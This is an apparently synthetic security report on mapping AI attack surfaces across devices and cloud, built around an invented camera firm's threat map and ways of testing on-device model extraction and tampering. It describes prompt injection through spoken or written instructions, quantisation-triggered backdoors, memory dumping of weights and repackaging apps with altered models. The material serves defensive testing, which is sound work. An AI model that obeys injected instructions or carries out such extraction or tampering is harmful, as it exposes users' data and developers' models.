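# Mapping and testing AI attack surfaces, from embedded devices to cloud-hosted models

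## Where a model runs and who can reach it

The attack surface of an AI system is all the points at which an attacker can affect the system or get information from it. The term comes from general computer security. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect, or take data out.

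AI systems have the same attack surface as other software, plus some of their own. A trained model consists largely of weights, which are numbers learned from data, and engineers can't check them for mistakes by reading them as they would code. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute a family of attacks to the statistical nature of machine learning.

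Inference is running a trained model on an input to get an output. It can take place on a chip inside a doorbell, in a phone app, on a company's own server or in a data centre that thousands of strangers share. The same model may run in all of these places, but different people can reach it in each, so a test that is important in one place may be pointless in another.

### One request, step by step

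*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on AI inside mobile apps, describes a skin cancer app. The user photographs a patch of skin, and the app converts the picture into the array of numbers its vision model expects. The model runs on the phone, and the app then shows a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist. If the model ran in the cloud, the phone would only take the picture, send a request and show the answer.

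An attack can begin at the input, before the model does any computation. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

Systems that use language models to read text are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows text supplied as data as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or message. It works because the application combines its trusted instructions and the untrusted text in a single prompt.

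Next, preprocessing code resizes the photograph and rescales its colours. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which someone repackages an Android app with altered resizing, rotation or colour code, which degrades the model's performance without changing the model file.

The app then needs the model artifact, which is the file or files a model ships in. These contain the model's weights, its structure, and extras such as a list of labels or the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a language model works with. Anyone who can write to these files can change what the model does, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. Model extraction means obtaining a model, or a working copy of it, without permission. An attacker who can read the files can copy them, while one who can only send queries has to reconstruct the model from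 its answers.

The inference runtime is the software that loads the artifact and computes the outputs. Developers sometimes encrypt the artifact, but the runtime usually needs the plain weights, so they appear in memory while the app runs. Huang and colleagues cite several tools that copy them from there. Like any software, the runtime also has bugs. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) searched public vulnerability records for *SoK*, a systematization of attacks on "compound" systems that combine several models with databases and tools. In those records, leaks usually came from reads past the end of a buffer, use of memory the program had already freed, malicious packages or weak access control.

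A model may do most of its arithmetic on an accelerator, which is a chip or part of a chip that speeds up this work, such as a GPU or a neural processing unit. The accelerator exchanges data with the rest of the machine through shared memory and a driver. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), commissioned by Google, describes security flaws in both. A flaw known as LeftoverLocals let one program on a GPU read another program's data, including users' prompts. Five of seven previously unknown Android flaws that defenders caught attackers exploiting in 2021 were in GPU drivers.

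The chip can also leak information without having a bug. In a side channel, information leaks through timing, power use, radiation or traffic size instead of through the output. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic emissions alone.

The last stage is the output. An attacker can learn about the model from its answers, especially if the app shows confidence scores along with labels. The app also uses a label list to translate the model's raw numbers into words, so someone who swaps two labels could change "melanoma" to "benign" without changing any weights. If a language model's output is used to start a program or send a message, a wrong answer causes the system to take a wrong action.

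Failures at different stages can combine. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a hypothetical chain in which a prompt injection triggers a bug in a software library. The bug makes the machine access the same rows of memory repeatedly, which flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold the model's weights (an effect known as Rowhammer). The damaged model then misclassifies objects. A team that tested each stage alone could well miss this chain.

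### Five settings

Deployments differ in who holds the hardware, who supplies the inputs, who can see the logs, and how a fix reaches the running system.

| Setting | Who holds the hardware | Who supplies inputs | Who can see logs | How a fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | The buyer, or whoever picks the device up | Sensors, and so anyone near them | Often nobody, unless the device reports home | Usually slowest: new firmware, if the maker offers it and the device can receive it |
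| Phones, PCs and browsers | The user | The user, and the authors of pages, files and messages the user opens | The user; the developer sees what the app sends back | An app update once the user installs it; a driver fix by way of chip and device makers; in a browser, often the next page load |
| Servers run by the customer | The organisation | Staff, clients, stored documents | The organisation's administrators | As soon as administrators notice a release and install it |
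| Shared cloud services | The provider | Many customers and their users | The provider; each customer sees its own requests | Potentially fastest: the provider changes the service once for everybody |
| Split between device and cloud | The user holds one part, the provider the other | The user, and whatever the device forwards | Each side sees its own part | On two schedules, so old and new versions may have to work together |

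Contracts or product design can change these usual arrangements. The speed of a fix depends mostly on how many parties have to act before it takes effect, though a careless cloud provider can still be slower than a diligent maker of door locks.

Microcontrollers are small, cheap chips inside sensors, locks and appliances. A model usually fits on one only after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Limited memory and speed also restrict which defences the chip can run. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues found that several strong countermeasures were too demanding for such chips, including TLS, the standard encryption for network traffic. Secure boot, which stops a chip from starting software without a valid signature, was still feasible.

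The developer hands the model over to the user when it runs on a phone, on a PC or in a browser. NCC Group counts a model as local if it runs on the device that receives the query, even when the model or other data come from elsewhere. A local assistant that summarises web pages therefore still processes text written by strangers. NCC Group also warns that when a vendor builds AI features firmly into a device, the user relies on that vendor for patches and cannot easily switch to another product while waiting.

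An organisation that runs its own server takes over much of this work, including watching for new releases of the runtime, the driver and every library in between. In return, it decides who gets an account, and its administrators can see everything that happens on the machine. Whether that access makes the system more or less secure depends on the administrators.

Shared cloud services are commonly multi-tenant, meaning that several customers use the same machines. Banerjee and colleagues explain that platform owners do this to use their hardware more fully. Customers have no physical access to the machines, cannot see who else is using them, and have to trust the provider. NCC Group adds that the links between GPUs and servers in a data centre make the system more complex than a consumer device with similar chips, and may broaden the attack surface.

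In some split systems, the device answers easy requests and passes hard ones to the cloud; in others, it computes the first layers of a model and a server computes the rest. Both designs place a trust boundary partway through the handling of a request, where data or control passes between parties that do not trust each other equally. NCC Group discusses a related case in which many devices share the computation of one model. The machines with the first and last layers are best placed to reconstruct the user's input and the model's output. NCC Group recommends this arrangement only where privacy and integrity are not critical, or where one owner controls all the machines.

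### Six access levels

An access level describes what the attacker can reach. Six of them cover the five settings:

- Input access: the attacker places content that the model reads. An example is the sender of an email that an assistant will summarise.
- Query access: the attacker calls the model and sees its outputs, as any customer with an account at a cloud service can.
- Artifact access: the attacker has the files. Someone who downloads an app and unpacks the model from it has reached this level.
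- Co-resident access: the attacker runs code on the same machine, for instance as another cloud customer whose program shares a GPU with the victim's.
- Physical access: the attacker holds the hardware, like a thief who has taken a smart camera off a wall and can attach probes to its circuit board.
- Operator access: the attacker administers the machine. A dishonest system administrator at a cloud provider is the standard example.

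Published schemes classify attackers' access differently. Banerjee and colleagues use four levels and rank physical access to hardware as the most powerful. Huang and colleagues use three levels, for attackers who control the input, reach the model, or observe and disturb its execution. Vassilev and colleagues separate query access from control over the outside resources a model uses, which is close to this report's distinction between query access and input access.

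The six levels of access are not strictly ordered. The sender of the email may never see the assistant's summary, and a person who downloads openly released weights has the whole artifact without access to any machine that serves it to others. One person can also hold several levels at once, as a phone's owner does. Chaining attacks can lower the level an attacker needs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Rowhammer normally requires the attacker's own program to run on the victim's machine, but in the chain that Banerjee and colleagues sketch, a hostile prompt triggers it remotely.

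Whose copy the attacker can reach also matters. Huang and colleagues regard artifact access as the more practical route on phones, because an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. Interfering with another user's running app is harder. They consider control over inputs less practical, since the phone's user normally decides what goes in. That seems right for the skin cancer app but less convincing for an assistant that reads incoming mail. Their own opening example also involves an attacker who alters the input by placing marks on traffic signs.

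### Attack surface, threat, vulnerability and risk

People often use "attack surface", "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" interchangeably, but the skin cancer app shows how they differ. Its attack surface includes the camera, the app package, the memory in which the model runs and the screen that shows the answer. A threat is someone or something that could do harm there, such as a rival company that wants the model without paying to train one. The model is then an asset, which *Glossary* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) defines as data or a system that a threat may target. A vulnerability is a weakness that would let the threat succeed, such as an unencrypted model file inside the app package. Risk, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, covers both the extent to which an event threatens the developer and how severe the outcome would be if it happened.

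These four can change independently. Encrypting the file at least partly fixes the weakness, but the package is still on the phone and therefore still part of the attack surface. If the developer had built the app on a model that anyone can download for free, the file would be just as exposed, but the developer would lose almost nothing if a rival copied it. The number of entry points is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know what they give access to and who wants it.

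### Does local inference shrink the attack surface?

Two reviews from 2026 disagree on whether running a model locally reduces its attack surface. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that local inference gives users direct control over the model and the data, reduces exposure to network attacks and "narrows the attack surface to the device itself". Data that never leaves a phone cannot leak from a provider's disk. But they concede that an attacker with physical or privileged software access can copy the complete model from the device's storage, and that many studies have found ways around the isolation that protects local models.

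Huang and colleagues acknowledge that running models on users' devices improves privacy and speed and allows offline use, but they hold that it also "introduces new attack surfaces as models are stored locally". The model is then outside the developer's control, and what an attacker learns from it can help in designing further attacks. They also concede that an exposed model does not by itself make the whole system exploitable. The attacker may be unable to control the victim's inputs or alter the file unnoticed, or may have only a partial copy of the model.

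Part of the disagreement is about whose assets are at risk. When Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a narrower attack surface, they are mainly concerned with the user's data and the network, while Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned with the developer's model. Running a model locally could reduce the entry points for attacks on the user but add entry points for attacks on the developer. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because users are also harmed when someone tampers with a model they rely on, and a local model that keeps fetching outside content is still exposed through the network.

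Neither review measured how attacks on device-hosted models compare with attacks on cloud-hosted ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 61 studies (71 according to their introduction) and excluded work that dealt only with cloud or server-side processing. Huang and colleagues excluded attacks purely on the cloud side. A direct test would run the same model on a device and in the cloud, with the same assets and the same starting access for attackers, and record what each attacker achieved.

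## How to draw the map of an AI system's attack surface

A map of an attack surface records where an attacker could reach a system, what access each place requires, and what the attacker could gain or damage there. Most teams start with a diagram and turn it into a table. The work has seven steps:

1. Fix the scope.
2. List every model, runtime, accelerator, data source and tool.
3. Draw the data flows between them.
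4. Mark the trust boundaries that the flows cross.
5. Write down which access levels are possible at each boundary.
6. Attach known threats from published catalogues.
7. Rank the entries.

*AI security testing*, guidance from the nonprofit software security foundation OWASP, likewise puts scope, a description of the system and the search for threats before any attack scenario. A team that starts with an attack tool will mostly test whatever that tool covers.

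An invented firm, used here as an example, has sold 200,000 home cameras, each with a person detector on a small chip. Its phone app contains a small language model that summarises the day's events. Shops can buy a recorder, which is a server they run themselves, with a larger detector on it. A language model on a shared cloud service answers customers' questions about their stored footage, such as when a parcel arrived.

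### Scope and inventory

The scope defines which machines the team will examine and whose losses count. The firm's engineers may think first of the detector, because it was expensive to train. Households care more about their footage, and non-customers who walk past a camera have an interest in it too. The firm counts all of these losses. It includes the servers that build and send updates, but leaves out the chip factory and the cloud provider's own staff. It records these exclusions so that nobody later assumes the unmapped parts are safe.

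A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI bill of materials extends that list to models and their dependencies. For each model, it should give the exact version, the supplier, a cryptographic hash that identifies the file, and any known details of the training data. It should also list the runtime, the accelerator, the data sources the model reads and the tools it can call. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, have fields for models and datasets.

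Each converted copy of a model needs its own line. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant while the weights have full precision and becomes active when a developer rounds them to eight-bit integers. If the firm lists only the detector its data scientists trained, it has no record of the file the cameras run.

Some models will be missing from everybody's records, but the tools attackers use to find models inside apps can help locate them. Huang and colleagues describe one that scans an unpacked app for file endings such as .tflite, and another that also looks for telltale words like "LSTM", a type of neural network. The firm can run both on its own releases. They could still miss a model that a compiler has turned into ordinary program code, so the team should also ask the people who build the software.

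Staff may be using AI services that nobody approved. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* reports that 89% of enterprise AI logins bypass company oversight. This is weak evidence about unlisted models inside products, because the figure is about employees with personal chatbot accounts and Akamai sells tools to control such use. It is still a reason to check network logs for AI services that are not on the list.

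In the example, the search finds a speech recogniser, which the app uses to transcribe what visitors say at the door so that the summariser can include it. Nobody at the firm had thought of the recogniser as one of their models because the phone's operating system supplies it.

### Data flows, boundaries and access

*Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), a slide deck from an OWASP conference, recommends starting with data flows, data provenance (where the data came from) and data governance (who may use it and how).

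The easiest way to find the flows is to follow one event through the system. A courier rings the bell and says something. Code on the camera shrinks the picture, and the detector labels it "person". The camera sends the label, a thumbnail and the sound to the phone, where the recogniser turns the sound into text and the summariser writes a sentence for the owner. The clip goes to the cloud for storage. Provenance matters here because the words in the transcript come from the courier, which means a stranger can give a language model input on somebody else's phone without touching the phone.

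Other flows, unrelated to answering requests, carry firmware updates from the firm to the cameras and diagnostic logs back. The firm does not retrain its detector on customers' clips. If it did, a clip from one household could change the detector in all the others, and the map would need another flow. NCC Group's *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) uses the term "persistent worlds" for systems in which one user's data can influence what another user receives.

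Trust boundaries around a language model are easier to overlook than the one between a shop's recorder and the internet. nccdavid recommends treating the model itself as a potential threat actor and denying it anything an attacker should not have. In one of the examples, a model that compares financial records can read several users' data at once, although the ordinary user interface blocks such access. The camera firm's cloud model similarly fetches clips from a store that holds every household's footage. The map therefore needs a boundary between the model and the store as well as one between the customer and the model. The first is worth drawing even if the model behaves well in nearly every conversation, because it takes little effort to add and prompts the team to ask which program checks that a clip belongs to the customer who asked about it.

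A boundary can also run through a single model. According to Huang and colleagues, developers sometimes put selected layers of a model on a phone inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret even from the device's operating system. The remaining layers run outside it.

At each boundary, the team then writes down which of the six access levels an outsider could have, and to whose copy. Anyone can buy one of the firm's cameras and open it. A buyer who reads out the detector gets the same file that the other 199,999 cameras run, but altering it changes only the buyer's own camera. The team therefore lists reading and altering as separate entries, even when they need the same access.

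### Which threat catalogues to use

A catalogue helps the team find attacks it might not have thought of. The five catalogues below were written for different purposes, and none fully covers systems outside the cloud.

STRIDE is a general list of security threats, not specific to AI, that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six threats: spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team checks for all six at every boundary, which works as well for a camera's update channel as for a website. But STRIDE doesn't clearly cover a burglar whose patterned shirt makes the detector miss him, since he has not forged an identity or altered any data in the system.

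MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. ATLAS is growing quickly. It had 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and 97 in version 5.5.0, according to the security vendor ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a team should write the version number on its map and check for a newer one.

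ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades help with ranking, although a low grade may only mean that few people have studied attacks on a particular kind of device.

ATLAS covers some attacks outside the cloud. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, reproduces an ATLAS entry on physical countermeasures such as wearing a patterned T-shirt or aiming a laser pointer at a sensor. MITRE's *October 2021* release notes (2021) list a case study of backdoored models in mobile apps. More recently, Cunningham and Dotter emphasise additions to ATLAS on language models and on agents, which are AI systems that act with little human oversight. These additions will help the firm more with its cloud model than with its cameras.

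NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The latest final edition is AI 100-2 E2025, published in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, renumbered SP 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, and the draft includes a new index of attacks on them. It also uses the term "SI systems" (SI stands for super intelligence), so a search for older terms may miss relevant passages. Until NIST finishes the new edition, the 2025 edition is the safer source for definitions that must stay fixed.

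The OWASP AI Exchange groups threats by whether they arrive through the model's input, during development or at runtime. The runtime threats include theft of a running model and leaks of input data. OWASP keeps revising the Exchange website, so a map should give the date the team consulted it.

The OWASP AI Testing Guide is closer to a checklist. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project. OWASP divides its 32 tests into four layers: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. Some tests, such as those for hallucinations and content bias, look for faults that can occur without an attacker. None of the 32 test titles mentions firmware or physical access.

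| Catalogue | Good for | What it misses outside the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Any boundary in any setting, including accounts and update channels | Mistakes that an attacker provokes in a model without breaking any software |
| MITRE ATLAS | Specific techniques, with case studies and a grade for the evidence | Much of what an attacker can do to a chip or circuit board |
| NIST's taxonomy | Exact names for attacks, and the goals and knowledge behind them | A guide to which attacks matter on which kind of device |
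| OWASP AI Exchange | Sorting threats by how they arrive; detailed advice on agents and document retrieval | Details of device hardware, since its testing advice leaves conventional security tests to other guides |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Turning a map into tests and dividing them among teams | Firmware and physical access, judging by the titles of its tests |

For the cameras, the firm also needs a catalogue for embedded devices, and MITRE offers two, EMB3D and the *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix*. EMB3D links each property of a device, such as a piece of hardware or a network service, to a set of threats, so the team can look up the items on its bill of materials. According to Forescout's *Securing the Unseen*, EMB3D leaves out threats with little or no documented use on embedded platforms, such as those seen mainly in cloud or mobile systems. The matrix, officially announced in January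 2026, has 218 techniques. Some are theoretical, and MITRE does not yet offer specific advice on countermeasures, so the matrix is better for finding entries than for ranking or fixing them.

For the phone, the firm can use the mobile part of ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 release restored a technique for delivering malicious apps by "other means". That technique fits an attacker who spreads an altered copy of the firm's app.

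Huang and colleagues define three adversaries, at the input, model and execution levels. As a further check on the models that run on a device, the team asks what each adversary could do to the detector and the summariser.

Some attacks need more than one kind of access. A backdoor in the detector has no effect until somebody shows the camera the trigger, so Huang and colleagues list backdoor attacks under both the input and the model level. Their scheme is less helpful for preprocessing. They class an attack on an app's resizing code as input-level, even though the attacker needs the app's files to take it apart and rebuild it. The team can avoid this ambiguity by drawing preprocessing code as a separate component.

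### The camera firm's map

The table below is the firm's map after the first six steps. Each threat is in the row for the boundary where the attacker gets in, even if the damage appears elsewhere. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* similarly distinguishes the components where a risk enters from those where somebody can notice it. A tampered update, for instance, enters at the update server, but owners would first notice it on their cameras.

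| Boundary | Access level | Asset | Threat | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street to camera lens | Input | Alerts about people | A pattern or a bright light hides a person from the detector | Microcontroller |
| Camera case to circuit board | Physical | The detector | A buyer copies the weights | Microcontroller |
| Update server to cameras | Operator | Firmware and detector on every camera | An intruder sends out a tampered update | Microcontroller |
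| Doorbell microphone to summariser | Input | The owner's summary | A visitor speaks an instruction that the summariser follows | Phone |
| App package to anyone who downloads it | Artifact | The summariser and its prompt | A rival copies them | Phone |
| Unofficial download site to phone | Artifact | Events and summaries | Somebody spreads an app with altered preprocessing code | Phone |
| Shop network to recorder | Query | Footage, and the recorder's availability | A guest on the shop's network uses a recorder that requires no login | Shop's own server |
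| Administrator account to recorder | Operator | Detector and logs | An installer swaps the detector and deletes the record | Shop's own server |
| Cloud model to footage store | Query | Other households' footage | A customer gets the model to fetch somebody else's clips | Shared cloud |
| Stored footage to cloud model | Input | Answers about footage | Text on a sign in view contains an instruction that the model follows | Shared cloud |
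| One cloud customer to another | Co-resident | Questions and answers | Another customer's program reads data left on a shared GPU | Shared cloud |
| Camera to cloud upload | Physical, then query | The record of what happened | A buyer extracts a key and uploads forged clips for other cameras | Split |
| Diagnostic logs to support staff | Operator | Thumbnails and transcripts | Somebody with a support account browses them | Split |

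Several entries on the map are only suspicions that the team still has to investigate. The forged clips matter for other households only if the cameras share a key or the cloud fails to check which camera sent a clip. The spoken instruction may do nothing worse than spoil one summary. The team can remove an entry once a test or a design change has ruled out the threat.

### Ranking the entries

The firm ranks entries by the access an attacker needs, the number of users one attack could reach, and the time a fix would take. Because these criteria often conflict, the firm starts with reach, moves an entry down if the access is hard to get, and uses fix time to order entries that are otherwise close. The fix times below are assumptions for the example.

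| Entry, most urgent first | Access needed | Users within reach | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model fetches other people's clips | An ordinary account | Every household with stored footage | Days, with one change in the cloud |
| Forged clips | One bought camera | Up to 200,000 cameras if they share a key | Months, because each camera needs a new key |
| Tampered update | Control of the update server | All 200,000 cameras | Months, and the firm must first regain control of the channel |
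| Person hidden from the detector | Standing in view | One household at a time, though the trick may work on every camera | Months, for retraining and new firmware |
| Spoken instruction | Speaking at the door | One household at a time | Weeks, through an app update |
| Written instruction in footage | Placing text in view | One household at a time | Days, with one change in the cloud |
| Browsing of diagnostic logs | A support account | Every household that sends logs | Days |
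| Data left on a shared GPU | Rented space on the same machine | Customers on that machine | Weeks, if the provider has to act |
| Recorder without a login | The shop's network | One shop per attack | Whenever each shop acts |
| Altered app | Persuading people to install it | Those who install it | Unclear, since the firm cannot update somebody else's copy |
| Swapped detector on a recorder | An administrator account | One shop | Days after the shop notices |
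| Copied detector | One bought camera | None directly | Never, for a copy already made |
| Copied summariser | A download | None directly | Never, for a copy already made |

The two copied models are at the bottom because the ranking counts users. If the firm ranked entries by its own financial losses, the copied detector could move close to the top.

The time to fix can greatly change the size of a problem. Suppose 90% of the 200,000 cameras install an update within 30 days of its release, leaving 20,000 still exposed. If the installations are spread evenly over the month, the updated cameras are exposed for an average of 15 days after the release. Total exposure for the month is then 180,000 × 15 + 20,000 × 30, or 3.3 million camera-days, and each further day adds another 20,000. A fix in the cloud model reaches every customer at once, so exposure ends on the day of release.

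The remaining 20,000 cameras are unlikely to be a random sample. Some will be offline, and others may be too old for the new firmware or belong to people who have lost their passwords. They may also be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new firmware to see what the update fixed.

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) offers a more formal way to rank entries. It combines business impact analysis with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The simulation calculates the remaining risk from experts' estimates. It can show how much the result depends on an uncertain estimate, but it cannot correct estimates that are all wrong in the same direction. For a first map, three plainly stated criteria are probably enough, as long as the team also records why it ranked one entry above another.

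### How maps go wrong

A common mistake is to draw the map from design documents without comparing it with the running system. The design of the firm's app does not mention the speech recogniser, so a map based on it would omit the visitor's spoken instruction. OWASP tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and the map should describe the production system too. To check its map, the firm can unpack the firmware it ships, record a day of network traffic from a camera, and test which services on a shop's recorder accept connections. Any component found this way but missing from the map is worth investigating, though it may prove harmless.

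People can agree on a map and still miss this mistake. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* reports an experiment in which different types of users tried to recreate an expert's threat model from a given system architecture. The results suggest that a tool with ready-made diagram symbols can help people reach the expert's conclusions. But everyone worked from the same architecture, so the experiment could not show whether such a tool helps when the architecture document is out of date.

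The camera firm's most urgent entry is behind the model's interface, between the model and the footage store. Other maps would miss it because they end at the interface, as if the attacker's only aim were to make the model say something bad. OWASP makes the same point about systems that retrieve documents for a model to read. The retrieval software fails the test if it returns a passage that the user has no right to see, even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

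The interface also stays open to attack when the model's output is hidden. nccdavid describes a service that reports only whether a joke is funny. An attacker may still be able to reconstruct the model's hidden instructions by getting it to answer yes-or-no questions about them with "funny" or "not funny". The firm should therefore include narrow outputs on its map, such as an alert that either appears or doesn't.

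Preprocessing code is easy to leave off the map because it looks routine. On the cameras, this code shrinks the picture, and an error in it affects every later step. In the cloud, it includes the software that decodes uploaded video. OWASP treats the programs that read incoming documents as ordinary software with ordinary security flaws, which an attacker can exploit whatever the model does, and the same is true of a video decoder.

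Update channels carry no user requests, so many diagrams omit them. Yet MITRE notes that supply-chain attackers have often focused on adding malicious code to legitimate software in distribution or update channels. The firm's map should show who can sign an update, where the signing key is, and whether a camera will accept an older version with known flaws. If the detector file is delivered separately from the rest of the firmware, it needs its own entry, since a camera might check the signature on one but not the other.

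Maps also tend to omit logs and other stored copies of data. The camera firm's logs contain thumbnails and transcripts, so they need as much protection as the footage. Investigators will also rely on them as evidence after an attack, and OWASP advises testing whether an AI agent can suppress or alter its own logs. Caches and search indexes can keep data that the owner believes is gone. When a customer deletes a clip, the team needs to know whether the cloud model can still find a description of it.

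Some parts of the system will go unexamined because a supplier refuses access or time runs out. These should stay on the map, marked as unexamined. OWASP recommends reporting gaps in test coverage as findings, including untested routes for incoming documents. For example, the firm cannot inspect the phone maker's code for the speech recogniser, but it can record that text from an unexamined model reaches the summariser and review that entry whenever the phone's operating system changes.

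## Testing whether a model can be copied or altered

The camera firm ranked copied models last, but someone who can copy a model's weights may also be able to change them. The firm's tests depend on where the model runs. On a phone, the attacker already has the model file, so the team measures how much work it takes to turn that file into a usable or altered model. In the cloud, the attacker can usually only query the model, so the team measures how much of it an attacker can recover from its answers.

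To test a model on a device, the team looks for it in the app package, then checks whether the file is encrypted, whether the unencrypted weights appear in memory while the app runs, and whether the app accepts an altered copy. The camera firm can do all of this with the summariser in its phone app. Extracting the detector from a camera's chip, for instance by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, requires laboratory equipment and a different kind of test.

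### Looking for the file

Searching for familiar file extensions finds many models but misses others. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 whose model files followed no clear naming convention. Their search tool, ModelXRay, therefore also looks at folder names, ignores files under 8 KB, and checks whether the app contains a machine learning library.

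In a trial on 438 apps, ModelXRay missed 30 of the 219 that had models, or about 14%. Sun and colleagues report a false negative rate of 6.8%, but they divided the misses by all 438 apps.

A search that finds no model is therefore weak evidence that an app doesn't use one. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine learning libraries but no models, so these apps must download their models after installation. Other developers compile the model into ordinary program code. This makes it harder to find, but several projects, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), try to turn such code back into a model. The firm knows where its own summariser is, so this step mostly shows how quickly an outsider would find it.

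A thief who finds the model file may still be unable to use it. A vision model may require pictures of a certain size and colour range, and its output may be a row of unlabelled numbers. A thief can often get past these obstacles. According to *NeuroDeX*, an earlier tool called DeMistify, which reuses the app's own code around the model, could run 82.73% of the models it was tried on.

### Checking for encryption

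Encrypted data looks random, and entropy measures how random a file looks. If *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, summed over the 256 possible values. Entropy is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all the values are equally common. Sun and colleagues found that unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and they treated 7.99 as the sign of encryption. Compressed files also score high, so they ruled those out by file type.

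This check covered 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 apps with on-device models, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

A later survey suggests that protection did not improve much. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, used ModelXRay on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 to 2023 and found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. They could extract 48.81% of all the models directly from the packages, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones, so unprotected models tended to be shared by more apps. The success rate rose over the four years. Both surveys predate the language models that phone apps have started to include, so they provide little evidence about how well those are protected.

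If the model file is unencrypted, an attacker can copy it with one download, and the team can report that without further testing. If it is encrypted, the team should then look for the key. Nayan and colleagues point out that some developers ship the key or licence in the same package as the model, so anyone who unpacks the app can get both.

### Looking in memory

The runtime usually needs the unencrypted weights, so Sun and colleagues wrote a second tool, ModelXtractor, that runs an app on the tester's own phone and monitors the areas of memory large enough to hold a model. They tried it on 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models. In 53 of them they never got the model to run, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted decrypted models from 18 of the other 29 (62%, although the paper prints 66%). Another 329 apps used the same models with the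 same protection, for a total of 347 apps.

One loan app encrypted its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the unencrypted weights still appeared in memory. For 12 of the 15 extracted models that Sun and colleagues list in detail, the tool captured the weights just before the app released the memory, so they had probably been there for some time.

Later attempts with the same method were less successful. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten randomly chosen encrypted models and got nothing usable from any of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *THEMIS* that the method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot study. Some extracted models lacked the description of their inputs and outputs, and some apps used decryption routines the tool didn't recognise.

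Ten failures out of ten should not reassure developers, because several of the apps blocked the testing software or never ran their models, so the test did not reach the protection. A team should distinguish three results: the weights appeared in memory, the model ran but the weights did not appear, or the model never ran. Only the second is evidence that the protection works, and it is fairly weak evidence if the tool searched for the wrong format.

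The camera firm can run a much better test than these outsiders could, because it has working accounts, can run the summariser whenever it likes, and knows the weights. Its team can search the app's memory for a distinctive stretch of those weights. The runtime may rearrange weights to suit the accelerator, so the team should also search for the rearranged form.

### Trying an altered copy

Google's TFLite, a very common format for models in apps, is meant to be read-only once the developer has converted the model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues got around this by building a writable copy from the format's published description. They took 403 apps from Google Play, extracted each model, changed some weights and rebuilt the app with the new model inside. This worked for 327 apps, or 81%. Their aim was to let app stores add ownership marks to models, but an attacker could use the same method to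 make other changes. In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to checks against repackaging and to unknown decryption routines.

For its own test, the firm should make a harmless change that visibly alters a known answer, such as having every summary start with the same odd word, so that the team can tell whether the app has loaded the altered model or gone back to the old one. The team then tries every way a model can reach the phone: a rebuilt app, a file swapped in the app's storage, and a model download.

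An app that runs the altered model has failed the test, but the severity depends on how an attacker could deliver that model to other people. An attacker who rebuilds the app has to persuade each victim to install it, whereas an altered file on the firm's download server would go to every customer. If the app refuses the altered file, the team should repeat the test with the checking code changed too, since that code also runs on the attacker's phone.

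### What an attacker can do with the weights

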